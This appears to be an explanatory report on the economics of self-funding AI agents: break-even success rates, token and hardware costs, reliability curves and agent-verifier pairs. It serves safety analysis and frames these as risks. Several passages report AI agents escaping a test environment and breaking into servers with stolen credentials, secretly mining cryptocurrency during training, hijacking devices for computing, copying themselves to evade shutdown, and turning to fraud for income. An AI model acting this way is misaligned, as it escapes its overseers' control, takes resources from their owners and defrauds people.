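# Whether AI agents could earn more than the cost of running themselves

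## What it means for an agent to break even

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can act towards a goal over many steps. The model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, reads the record of the task so far and picks an action, such as opening a web page, running a program or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Each pass through the loop costs money because a processor has to run the model. Engineers call the cost of running a trained model, as opposed to training it, its inference cost.

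AI agents nearly always depend on a sponsor, a person or firm that supplies their money, accounts or computing. When the sponsor stops paying, the agent stops. A self-funding agent would have no human sponsor and would pay its running costs from its own income. It breaks even when its expected income equals all its running costs over the same period.

Such an agent needs to buy fairly few things. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based payment system for agents, lists rented processors, credits for calling a model, file storage and the labour of more specialised agents. There are also payment fees and the occasional outside service. The model is usually the largest expense. In the trial behind Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, they earned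 nothing and together used about $2,800 of inference, or roughly $133 per agent per day, and spent $360 on everything else.

An agent can avoid some of these costs for a while. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that copy themselves, notes that several hosting companies have free tiers good enough to run the loop. Those tiers do not cover the model calls, though, and the essay concludes that an agent on its own will eventually have to raise money.

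### Why income matters for safety

Safety researchers worry about agents that escape human control and copy themselves across the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides this into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing itself on new machines, obtaining the money or computing to run new copies, and keeping its access to those machines. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, with results from the third quarter of 2025, found that the best models were better at obtaining computing and money than at the later steps. But the tests ran in simplified, controlled settings, with tasks like signing up for a cloud account or persuading a simulated person to pay. An agent can pass them without earning enough to cover a month's running costs.

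*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said a swarm of agents could take over the internet in as little as six to twelve months. Sceptics reply that the agents in these incidents were pursuing goals that humans had set, and one sceptic, the computer scientist Vishal Misra, blamed very lax security around the tests. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which remains hypothetical, from breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of confinement, which AI systems have already done.

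After a full escape, an agent that paid for its computing and earned nothing could run only until its cash ran out. With $3,000 and the $133 daily cost of the Bottleneck Labs trial, that would take about three weeks. An agent that broke even could remain a nuisance indefinitely. One that earned more than its running cost could spend the margin on copies of itself, so the nuisance could grow.

### The condition, and the level at which it applies

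Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the standard statement of the condition. Their term covers a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human participation. It funds itself if, over some chosen period such as a day or a week,

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries.

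Inference here means model calls, or the processor time to run a model directly. Tools are outside services that charge for use, and cloud means rented servers and storage. The transaction term covers only fees on cryptocurrency transfers. This is much narrower than what economists call transaction costs, which include everything it costs to find customers, win their trust, get paid and spend the money. Retries are the waste from failed attempts.

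The condition is about expected values, so an agent can meet it on average and still run out of money in a bad fortnight, because no sponsor tops up its account. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent hold reserves.

They define four levels of agent. A level 1 agent can browse, write code and call services, but a sponsor provides its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end it by switching off the process. A level 2 agent holds and spends its own funds and meets the condition above. A level 3 agent can also set up new instances of itself on other machines, and its lineage survives if copies appear faster than they are shut down. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or a type of work is no longer available.

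Level 2 is the break-even level because the agent no longer needs a sponsor's money. The higher levels build on it, since a copy needs a server and inference from its first hour. But an agent at level 2 still has little protection from shutdown. It runs on one host or behind one account tied to somebody's identity, and whoever runs that host can disable it however much money it has.

The paper by Qu and colleagues became more cautious about how close existing agents come to level 2. The March 2026 draft illustrated the idea with a hypothetical agent that earns $5 and pays $0.75 in running costs, and it cited benchmarks as showing that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. The April version dropped that reading of the benchmarks. It describes the evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods as limited, and it criticizes evaluations for seldom measuring revenue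 and cost together. Both versions keep the central claim that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility.

### Three ways of getting computing

The break-even condition lists inference as a single item, but an agent can get inference in very different ways, and evidence about one way is of little use in judging the others.

Most agents today rent a model by the token, the unit of text that providers use to measure and price usage. The provider owns the model and the processors, and the agent pays for the text it sends and receives, so an idle agent costs next to nothing. Such agents differ from one another only in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes, according to *Personality self-replicators*, and an agent can copy its files to a new server in about a second. But a provider that spots the agent can cut it off, although the agent may then be able to switch to another provider.

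An agent can instead run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, on processors that it rents by the hour. No model provider can then refuse it service. But the agent has to move far more data when it relocates, roughly a terabyte for a model of 500 billion parameters, and it pays for the processors whether or not it has work.

An agent can also avoid paying for computing by hijacking someone's machines or stealing access to them. Because someone else then pays for the chips and electricity, even cryptocurrency mining is all profit for the agent. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a mild case, in which a research team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during its training.

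An agent that doesn't pay for computing may get very little of it, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter open model across them. The model ran at less than half a token per second, or under 43,200 tokens a day. The researchers estimated that even a network the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million hijacked devices, would have about the computing power of 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips. An agent that relies on unpaid computing is limited by slow hardware and the chance that somebody notices it. It hardly needs an income, so its survival would not show whether agents can break even.

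### The break-even success rate

An agent covers its costs in a weak sense when a job brings in more than the extra spending it causes, which economists call the job's marginal cost. It covers them in a strong sense when its total income covers its total spending, including the server that runs overnight, the hours without customers and what it spent before its first sale. An agent can keep itself running only if it meets the strong sense, but many optimistic calculations use the weak one.

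A little algebra separates them. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at paid jobs each day and each attempt costs c. It also pays a fixed amount F per day regardless of how much it works. A finished job sells for v, of which a marketplace or payment service keeps a share f, and a failed job earns nothing. If the agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts, it takes in n × s × v × (1 − f) a day and spends nc + F. Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the break-even success rate:

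s = (nc + F) / (nv(1 − f))

Take some invented numbers: 20 attempts a day at $2 each, $3 of fixed cost, a price of $10 and a 10% fee. Spending is $43 a day. If every attempt succeeded, the agent would keep $180. The break-even rate is 43/180, or about 24%, so it must finish nearly five jobs out of 20. Another way to put it uses cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of jobs finished acceptably. With the fixed cost counted in, that figure is $9 at break-even, exactly what the agent keeps from each sale. (The formula needs no separate term for retries, because c already applies to every failed attempt.)

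With the same numbers, an extra job is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 2/9, or about 22%. An agent that succeeds 23% of the time therefore gains on average from each job it tries, but still loses $1.60 a day.

The gap between the two senses is small here because nearly all the costs rise and fall with the work. The costs of an agent that rents hardware do not. Suppose one agent pays by the token, as above, and another pays a flat $43 a day for a server and nothing per attempt, with the price and the fee unchanged. These figures are also invented, and the top row assumes that the server can handle the load.

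| Attempts a day | Break-even rate, paying by the token | Break-even rate, renting hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 31% | out of reach |

Renting a server is cheaper than paying by the token if the agent has plenty of customers, but it loses money if there are few. At four attempts a day, even a perfect worker would keep only $36 against a $43 server bill. In reply to people who think self-sufficiency is too difficult, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all of the time, and that a narrow field or an occasional good spell is enough. That is a fair point about an agent that pays by the token, because it costs little while idle. An agent that rents a server has to give it up between good spells and find another later.

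Start-up losses add to F. If the agent spends $300 before its first sale and has to recover the money within 30 days, its fixed cost rises by $10 a day and the break-even rate in the first example goes from 24% to 29%. Actual start-up losses could be much larger. *On economics of ASI agents*, a set of cost calculations from early 2026, treats setting up a freelance business (a web presence, a way to take payment, a supply of clients) as a single plan of about 160 hours of human work. It estimates that even an agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would have a 16% chance of completing the plan. Such an agent would pay for about six attempts, on average, to get one business set up.

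An estimate can also easily leave out a cost altogether. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent ran a small phone-app company for 24 hours. The agent's bank balance fell from $350 to $250.50, a drop of $99.50, but the lab put the loss at $447, more than four times as much. The lab had supplied unlimited tokens, which presumably account for most of the difference.

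The formula can make an agent look more profitable than it would be. It counts only the cost of the attempt when a job fails, but an angry customer may also want a refund or get the agent's account closed. It takes the number of attempts as given, but the agent may not find that much work. It also treats price and success rate as independent, even though better-paid jobs tend to be longer and agents fail more often on long jobs.

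### The answers on offer

There are four main views on whether agents will break even. Some people expect that they will. Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, while *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives no date but says agents will eventually be reliable enough to finish jobs with little oversight and cheap enough for profits to exceed costs. Others think unreliability will prevent it. In the model in *On economics of ASI agents*, the number of attempts needed to finish a job rises so steeply with the job's length that cheaper inference cannot make up for it. A third view is that competition will remove the profit, because any firm can use an equal or better model for the same work, with cheaper computing and a name that customers trust. Finally, Qu and colleagues warn that illegal income changes the calculation,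 because an agent seeking steady revenue may find that fraud or spam pays far better than honest work.

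## Price records: what an hour of agent work costs

In the break-even formula, c is the cost of one attempt at a job. For an agent that pays by the token, c depends on how many tokens it uses and their price. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's public price list, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on general sale. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, costs half as much. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple tasks in bulk, costs $0.10 and $0.50, or five times that for a request with more than 100,000 input tokens.

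An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so Fable 5.2 can read one for two cents. Agents run up large bills because they read the same text many times.

### How re-reading adds up

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. At each step, the software that runs the agent sends the model the whole record of the task so far, and the provider charges for all of it again. As a result, the bill grows with the square of the session's length, as the software engineer Cahid Arda Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, points out. If an agent starts with S tokens of instructions and each step adds g tokens to the record, then over N steps it sends

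total input = NS + gN(N − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with a record of 10,000 tokens and takes 100 steps in an hour. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, 500 written by the model and the rest returned by its tools. By the end the record is about 210,000 tokens long, but the model has read 10.9 million tokens because it rereads the whole record at each step. Over 200 steps it would read 41.8 million, nearly four times as many.

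Providers soften this with caching. They store the record in processed form and charge less when the next call reuses it. For Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the normal input price, while storing new text for five minutes costs $10 per million. At list prices, the example hour costs:

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $89.20 | $6.22 |
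| Opus 5.5 | $44.60 | $4.18 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $4.52 | $0.60 |

With caching, the Fable 5.2 bill splits almost evenly between re-reading old text, storing new text and writing output, at about $2 each.

Those token counts are invented, but the recorded costs of real use are in the same range or higher. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial averaged about $5.50 an hour. In *Two Meters*, the software developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of logs from a coding agent. On Fable 5, an average turn cost $0.42, and cache reads made up 67% of that. At that model's cache price of $1 per million tokens, the agent must have re-read about 280,000 tokens per turn. Fable 5.1 cut the cache price to $0.25, and the average cost of a turn fell to $0.26. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its rates by another 20% on November 9, 2026. At the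 new rates, the same turn would cost about $0.21, and 100 turns would cost about $21.

Anthropic's price list includes a much cheaper example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 for $0.58, or $0.43 with caching. But that session uses only 50,000 input tokens. The agent in the 100-step example would use that many in its first four steps.

Caching helps a busy agent more than one that has to wait for customers. If more than five minutes pass between calls, the stored record expires and the agent has to pay to store it again. For a record of 208,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, that costs $2.08 each time. The agent can instead pay $16 per million tokens to keep the record for an hour, or discard most of it and work from a summary.

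A flat-rate subscription can cost far less than list prices, but providers limit how much of the difference they will absorb. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* says that OpenAI let users of OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, connect it to a $23 monthly subscription. The example agent, running around the clock on Fable 5.2, would cost nearly $4,500 a month at list prices. Anthropic blocked OpenClaw and similar programs from its subscriptions because it judged the computing they used unsustainable at a flat rate. It also caps ordinary subscribers' use, and paddo collected complaints from people who had used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. A self-funding agent can't count on a discount that a provider may withdraw, so the list price is the safer assumption.

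### Running time and human-equivalent work

These are all costs per hour of running time. Cost can also be measured per human-equivalent hour, by dividing the cost of a job by the time a skilled person would need for it. If the $6.22 run finishes a job that would take a skilled person four hours, it costs about $1.56 per human-equivalent hour. If it fails, the agent has spent $6.22 and has no finished work to sell.

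In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research operation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this meant 24.8 hours of running time, added up over all the agents working at once, including those that other agents had started. It did not mean that the agents did three days' worth of human work.

The lowest hourly figure in circulation is also for running time. Qu and colleagues cite the developer's figure of about $1 an hour, under certain configurations, for MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Running an agent around the clock at that rate would cost $24 a day, less than a fifth of the daily cost in the Bottleneck Labs trial. How much work that dollar buys depends on how much the model finishes in an hour.

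The model's speed limits how much an hour of writing can cost for a single agent. *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists that model's output speed as 98 tokens a second, as measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Writing nonstop at that speed, the model would produce about 353,000 tokens in an hour, and the output alone would cost $14. Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which an agent has little reason to buy unless a customer needs the work quickly. It runs at up to 2.5 times the speed for double the token price, which could raise the hourly cost to about $70.

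### When an agent rents its own chips

When an agent hosts an open-weight model, the cost of an hour of work depends on how heavily the hardware is used. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the agent would need 13 of them just to hold a one-terabyte model, or seven if it compressed the model to half that size.

Chips like these cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a November 2026 listing from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, its owner has to take in about 86 cents for every hour of those four years to recover the purchase price. The rent also has to cover electricity, the building, idle time and profit. The table uses an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour to compare the cost of one busy hour for an agent that buys tokens at the MiniMax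 rate, one that rents a single chip for a small model and one that rents 13 chips for a large model.

| Busy hours a day | Buying tokens | Renting one chip | Renting 13 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $1 | $2 | $26 |
| 8 | $1 | $6 | $78 |
| 2 | $1 | $24 | $312 |

Even the agent that works around the clock pays far more to run a large model by itself than to buy tokens. A chip fetches the model's parameters from memory once for a whole group of requests, so adding requests to the group costs little. A provider with thousands of customers can keep those groups full, but a single agent sends only one request at a time. On these assumptions, 26 agents would have to share the 13-chip server all day to get the cost down to $1 an hour each, if the server could handle the load.

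Small models make self-hosting more realistic. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models within about a year. An agent could therefore rent one chip and run a model roughly as good as the previous year's best, though it would still have to pay for the chip overnight, even if it had no work.

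### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than threefold a year, though the decline varied a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which is closer to what an agent pays because it depends on the number of tokens used as well as their price. The study took the lowest token price for each model from copies of Artificial Analysis's website archived between April 2024 and October 2025, then estimated the trend by regression, with quality held constant. It found that the price of a fixed benchmark result falls by a factor of about five to ten each year.

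Anthropic's price list shows a recent drop. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much for short requests and half as much for long ones.

If prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, an hour that costs $6.22 today would cost $0.62 to $1.24 a year from now, for the same work at the same quality. This is the strongest reason to expect that the cost, c, will stop being an obstacle for an agent whose type of job stays the same.

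But people who run agents often spend more per task, because they move to better models and let them work longer. *The Price of Progress* found that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at their highest effort settings, the newer model used 140 million output tokens and the older one 83 million, as paddo reports. The cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69, even though Anthropic had cut the cache price by three quarters. This increase was avoidable, since Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5's best score at a lower setting, for less than half the cost of its own highest setting. A self-funding agent would have to choose its model and effort setting carefully, because it pays for every extra token out of its own sales.

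### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

Falling token prices therefore don't show whether the best agents are getting cheaper relative to people. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that they might be getting relatively more expensive. He used time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially, but Ord worried that costs might be growing even faster, in which case the horizons METR reports would grow faster than those anybody could afford to use. If horizons and costs both tripled every year, an agent would stay at the same fraction of a human's cost, but faster growth in costs would make it less competitive.

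METR had published a chart of the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. Write h(b) for the horizon a model reaches with a budget of b dollars per task. Ord's hourly cost is then

hourly cost = b / h(b)

At low budgets, a model's time horizon grows proportionally faster than the budget, so the cost per human-equivalent hour falls. The hourly cost rises once the horizon starts growing more slowly than the budget. Ord called the budget with the lowest hourly cost the model's sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

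The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near the limits of what each model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

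Ord doubted some of the numbers. OpenAI's models looked far more expensive than those from Anthropic and xAI, and METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower, and he warned against relying on the comparison with human wages at the full horizon.

A 2026 reply to Ord drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data on individual tasks. It divided the estimated cost of each successful run by what a human would have cost for the same task, using tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as each model's horizon. The ratio for recent leading models was typically about 3%, and it had not risen as models improved. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, that would be about $3.60 per human-equivalent hour. The reply also estimated that limiting spending to one thirty-second of the human cost would have slowed the growth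 of horizons only slightly, and they would still have doubled about every three months.

The reply's main objection is that Ord's formula overstates hourly costs by dividing a model's budget by its time horizon. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks, which need a large budget, raise it. Suppose a model solves one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $20 each. With a budget of $20, the long successes might raise the fitted horizon to two hours. Ord's method would then give $10 an hour, even though the model did the short tasks for $1 an hour and the long ones for $2.50 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The reply estimated that the method overstated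 costs by a factor of nine to 64, depending on the model.

This objection seems right about the level of costs, because an agent that pays by the token pays for what it uses, not the most it was prepared to spend. The objection also weakens the evidence for the trend Ord found, since an error that varies so much between models could create or hide a trend. Ord's trend also relied heavily on the two OpenAI models whose prices he doubted.

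The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mainly on the tasks that happen to be cheap. A self-funding agent must also pay for its failures. At the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success, so if both cost the same, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost. If a failed run typically goes on ten times as long before the agent gives up, it is 33%. When the reply included failures, the median ratio rose for several of OpenAI's older reasoning models and hardly changed for most others. However, a median can hide a few very expensive failures, which the agent would still have to pay for.

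The token costs are also somewhat uncertain. METR's data gave only a total token count for each run, so the reply assumed an even split between input and output and averaged their prices. It checked this against a few runs with known costs and found it reasonable. But agents that re-read long records from a cache use far more input than output, and most of that input is very cheap. This kind of error would mostly affect the 3% level, not the trend.

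Even at 33%, the agent would be much cheaper than the engineer, so the cost of inference probably doesn't stop an agent from breaking even on tasks the model can do. But success rates fall as jobs get longer, and each extra failure raises the cost per success.

### What OpenAI spends on agents

Agent use by OpenAI's researchers shows how high bills can go when the work seems worth it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. In mid-August it had been a little over $600, according to Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI. That increase fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

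The agents also got better at the work. In October they completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

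Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. Dividing $2,400 by 46 gives roughly $50 per running hour. The estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it is far above the $6.22 example and the $1 reported for MiniMax M2.5. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower, since it doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

This spending does not prove that agent work sells for more than it costs. OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks, check the results and discard the bad ones, and some of them complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". The company does seem to value the work highly. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, The Rundown AI reports. But that is what the work is worth to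 a sponsor with its own experts and a use for the results. An agent without a sponsor would have to find a stranger willing to pay for its work.

An agent running around the clock needs $24 of sales a day to cover its inference at $1 an hour, and about $149 at $6.22 an hour. Price records don't cover what agents earn or whether they can find buyers.

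## Reliability models: what a finished job costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability P, an agent needs 1/P attempts, on average, to finish a job. Its cost per finished job is therefore c/P, before any fixed costs. An agent that succeeds one time in 20 pays 20 times as much per finished job as one that never fails.

P falls as jobs get longer, and there are two common models of how fast.

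### Two curves for the same data

Ord proposed the simpler one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It treats an attempt like a radioactive atom. At every moment there is some chance that the agent makes a mistake it can't recover from, and that chance, called the hazard rate, stays the same throughout the task. An agent that gets through one hour of work half the time gets through two hours a quarter of the time and three hours an eighth of the time. If t is the length of the task and T is the agent's time horizon, both in skilled-human time, then

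P = 0.5^(t/T)

The reasoning is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps.

A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents fail on short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts. The Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last, can allow for this. It adds a shape parameter, k:

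P = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's model. With a smaller k, the agent does worse than Ord's model predicts on tasks shorter than T and better on longer ones. At k = 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with METR's finding. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits by Hamilton that put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. Ord has since accepted that the hazard rate probably isn't constant.

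The table gives the chance of success for a one-day and a one-week job, with the average number of attempts per success in brackets. The best measured horizon was about 5 hours in January 2026 and 27 hours in November.

| Job | Horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 hours | 33% (3.0) | 38% (2.6) |
| 40 hours | 5 hours | 0.4% (256) | 5% (20) |
| 8 hours | 27 hours | 81% (1.2) | 74% (1.3) |
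| 40 hours | 27 hours | 36% (2.8) | 40% (2.5) |

The choice of curve affects the cost most when a job is much longer than the horizon. With a 5-hour horizon, the 40-hour job costs 13 times as much under one curve as under the other, but with a 27-hour horizon the two costs are nearly equal.

Both curves depend only on the ratio of t to T. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. An agent taking small jobs should therefore prefer 30-minute ones, which are about as likely to succeed as 2-minute jobs and should pay much more.

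### A price cut or a longer horizon?

The forum post *On economics of ASI agents* uses these curves to compare agents with people. It assumes that a step costs $0.22 and that an agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, or $17.60 per human-equivalent hour. A person costs $150 an hour. The agent's cost per success is then

$17.60 × t × 2^((t/T)^k)

Halving the price halves the cost of every finished job, whatever its length. A longer horizon T saves little on short jobs but a great deal on very long ones, because T is in the exponent. With the post's 5-hour horizon, a 40-hour job costs about $180,000 to complete with the agent under constant hazard and $13,700 under the Weibull curve, while a person would do it for $6,000. According to the post, cheaper inference cannot overcome this.

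That conclusion is too strong. Setting the agent's cost per success equal to the human's cost gives the longest job on which the agent is cheaper:

longest job = T × (log₂(150/17.60))^(1/k)

This limit is 3.1 horizons under constant hazard and 5.0 horizons at k = 0.7, or 84 and 135 hours for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles both limits. A tenfold price cut raises them slightly more, by factors of 2.1 and 2.8. The next table shows the cost per success at a 27-hour horizon and k = 0.7.

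| Job | Human | Agent | Agent, price cut tenfold | Agent, horizon doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $190 | $19 | $170 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $1,750 | $175 | $1,230 |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $31,300 | $3,130 | $12,400 |
| 640 hours | $96,000 | $6.5 million | $650,000 | $560,000 |

The price cut saves more than the doubled horizon on any job shorter than about 590 hours, or about 180 hours under constant hazard. In both cases, a person would do longer jobs for less than an agent with either improvement.

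However, horizons double much faster than prices fall tenfold. *The Price of Progress* reports that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, so a tenfold cut takes 12 to 17 months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows at least tenfold in that time. The post is therefore probably right that the horizon matters most, but the reason is how fast it is growing.

The post's $17.60 may also be too high. The reply to Ord discussed earlier implies a cost of about $3.60 per human-equivalent hour for successful runs near the horizon. At that price, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would be cheaper than a person on jobs of up to about 300 hours.

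### Paying someone to check the work

An agent can retry a failed job only if somebody notices that it failed. The post assumes that a person reviews every attempt and spends a fifth as long on it as they would need to do the job themselves. At $150 an hour, review costs $30 for each hour the job would take a person, compared with $17.60 for inference, so review makes up 63% of the total. Under other plausible settings, the post estimates that share at 45% to 70%.

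For the 40-hour job, an agent with a 27-hour horizon costs $1,750 in inference and $2,990 in review per success. The total of $4,740 is not far below the human's $6,000, and cheaper inference can reduce only the $1,750. Even if inference were free, the agent would have to succeed more than 20% of the time to cost less than the human, because at lower success rates reviewing its attempts would take longer than doing the job by hand. At k = 0.7, that rules out jobs of more than about 90 hours.

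A self-funding agent would have to hire reviewers, leave its customers to find the mistakes, or choose work that a program can check. The post expects agents to become viable first in work with cheap automatic checks, such as code with tests, formal proofs and trading strategies that can be tested on past data. Agents are also better at this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

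### The agent-verifier pair

An agent could also have another AI model check its work. The post models such a pair in November 2027, when it projects that horizons will reach 40 hours. The pair takes 40-hour jobs, so half of its attempts succeed. The verifier would catch 90% of the failures if its mistakes were unrelated to the worker's, but similar models tend to miss the same things, so the post halves that to 45%. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier stops about 22 of the 50 failures, and the pair delivers the other 78 jobs, of which 64% are good. Each delivery costs about $1,000 and sells for $6,000. With nine steady clients, the post estimates a profit of $237,000 a month, or between $2 million and $3 million a year.

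Some of the post's figures are inconsistent. If the verifier's mistakes were independent, it would stop 45 of the 50 failures, and 50 of the 55 deliveries (91%) would be good, but the post gives 81%. The post's cost of $448 per delivery for this better pair is also too low. A single attempt costs $704 at the post's own prices, and the pair would need nearly two attempts per delivery, so the cost should be at least $1,280. For a 160-hour plan at a 40-hour horizon, the post gives a 16% chance of success in some places and 12.5% in another. The formula gives 16%. The $1,000 cost per delivery uses the early-2026 price of $0.22 a step, but the post's timeline has the price rising to $0.50 by November 2027, which would raise the cost to about $2,300.

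The pair would still cover its running costs after all of these corrections. Even if customers refused to pay for any bad jobs, it would collect an average of about $3,900 per delivery.

The assumption about demand is much more doubtful. At the post's margin of $3,923 per delivery, a profit of $237,000 a month takes about 60 deliveries, or nearly seven per client. Each client would have to order about $40,000 of work a month from an unknown supplier that gets a third of its jobs wrong. The post accounts for dissatisfied clients leaving, but it acknowledges that it has no data on how often clients come and go. Real agents have had trouble making any sales, and the seven in the Bottleneck Labs trial earned nothing in 72 hours. The price is also uncertain. If other sellers using the same models pushed it down from $6,000 to about $1,550, then even at the lower cost of $1,000 per delivery, the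 pair would only break even.

A reliability model can rule out a type of job by showing that the agent would spend more on failed attempts than a customer would pay for a finished job, but it can't show that an agent would make money, because the price and the number of customers are inputs to the model.

### Getting the business started

The pair has to carry out the 160-hour start-up plan before it has any clients. The post's 16% chance of success per attempt is for November 2027, assuming a 5-hour horizon in February 2026 that doubles every seven months. Ten attempts would then have an 83% chance of at least one success.

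Horizons have grown faster than that. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12 with a model released two and a half months after the previous leader, though the 95% confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The post's schedule put 27 hours at about July 2027.

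With a 27-hour horizon and k = 0.7, the start-up plan works out as follows:

- The plan is 160/27 = 5.93 horizons long, and 5.93^0.7 = 3.47.
- One attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^3.47, or about 9%.
- At least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%.

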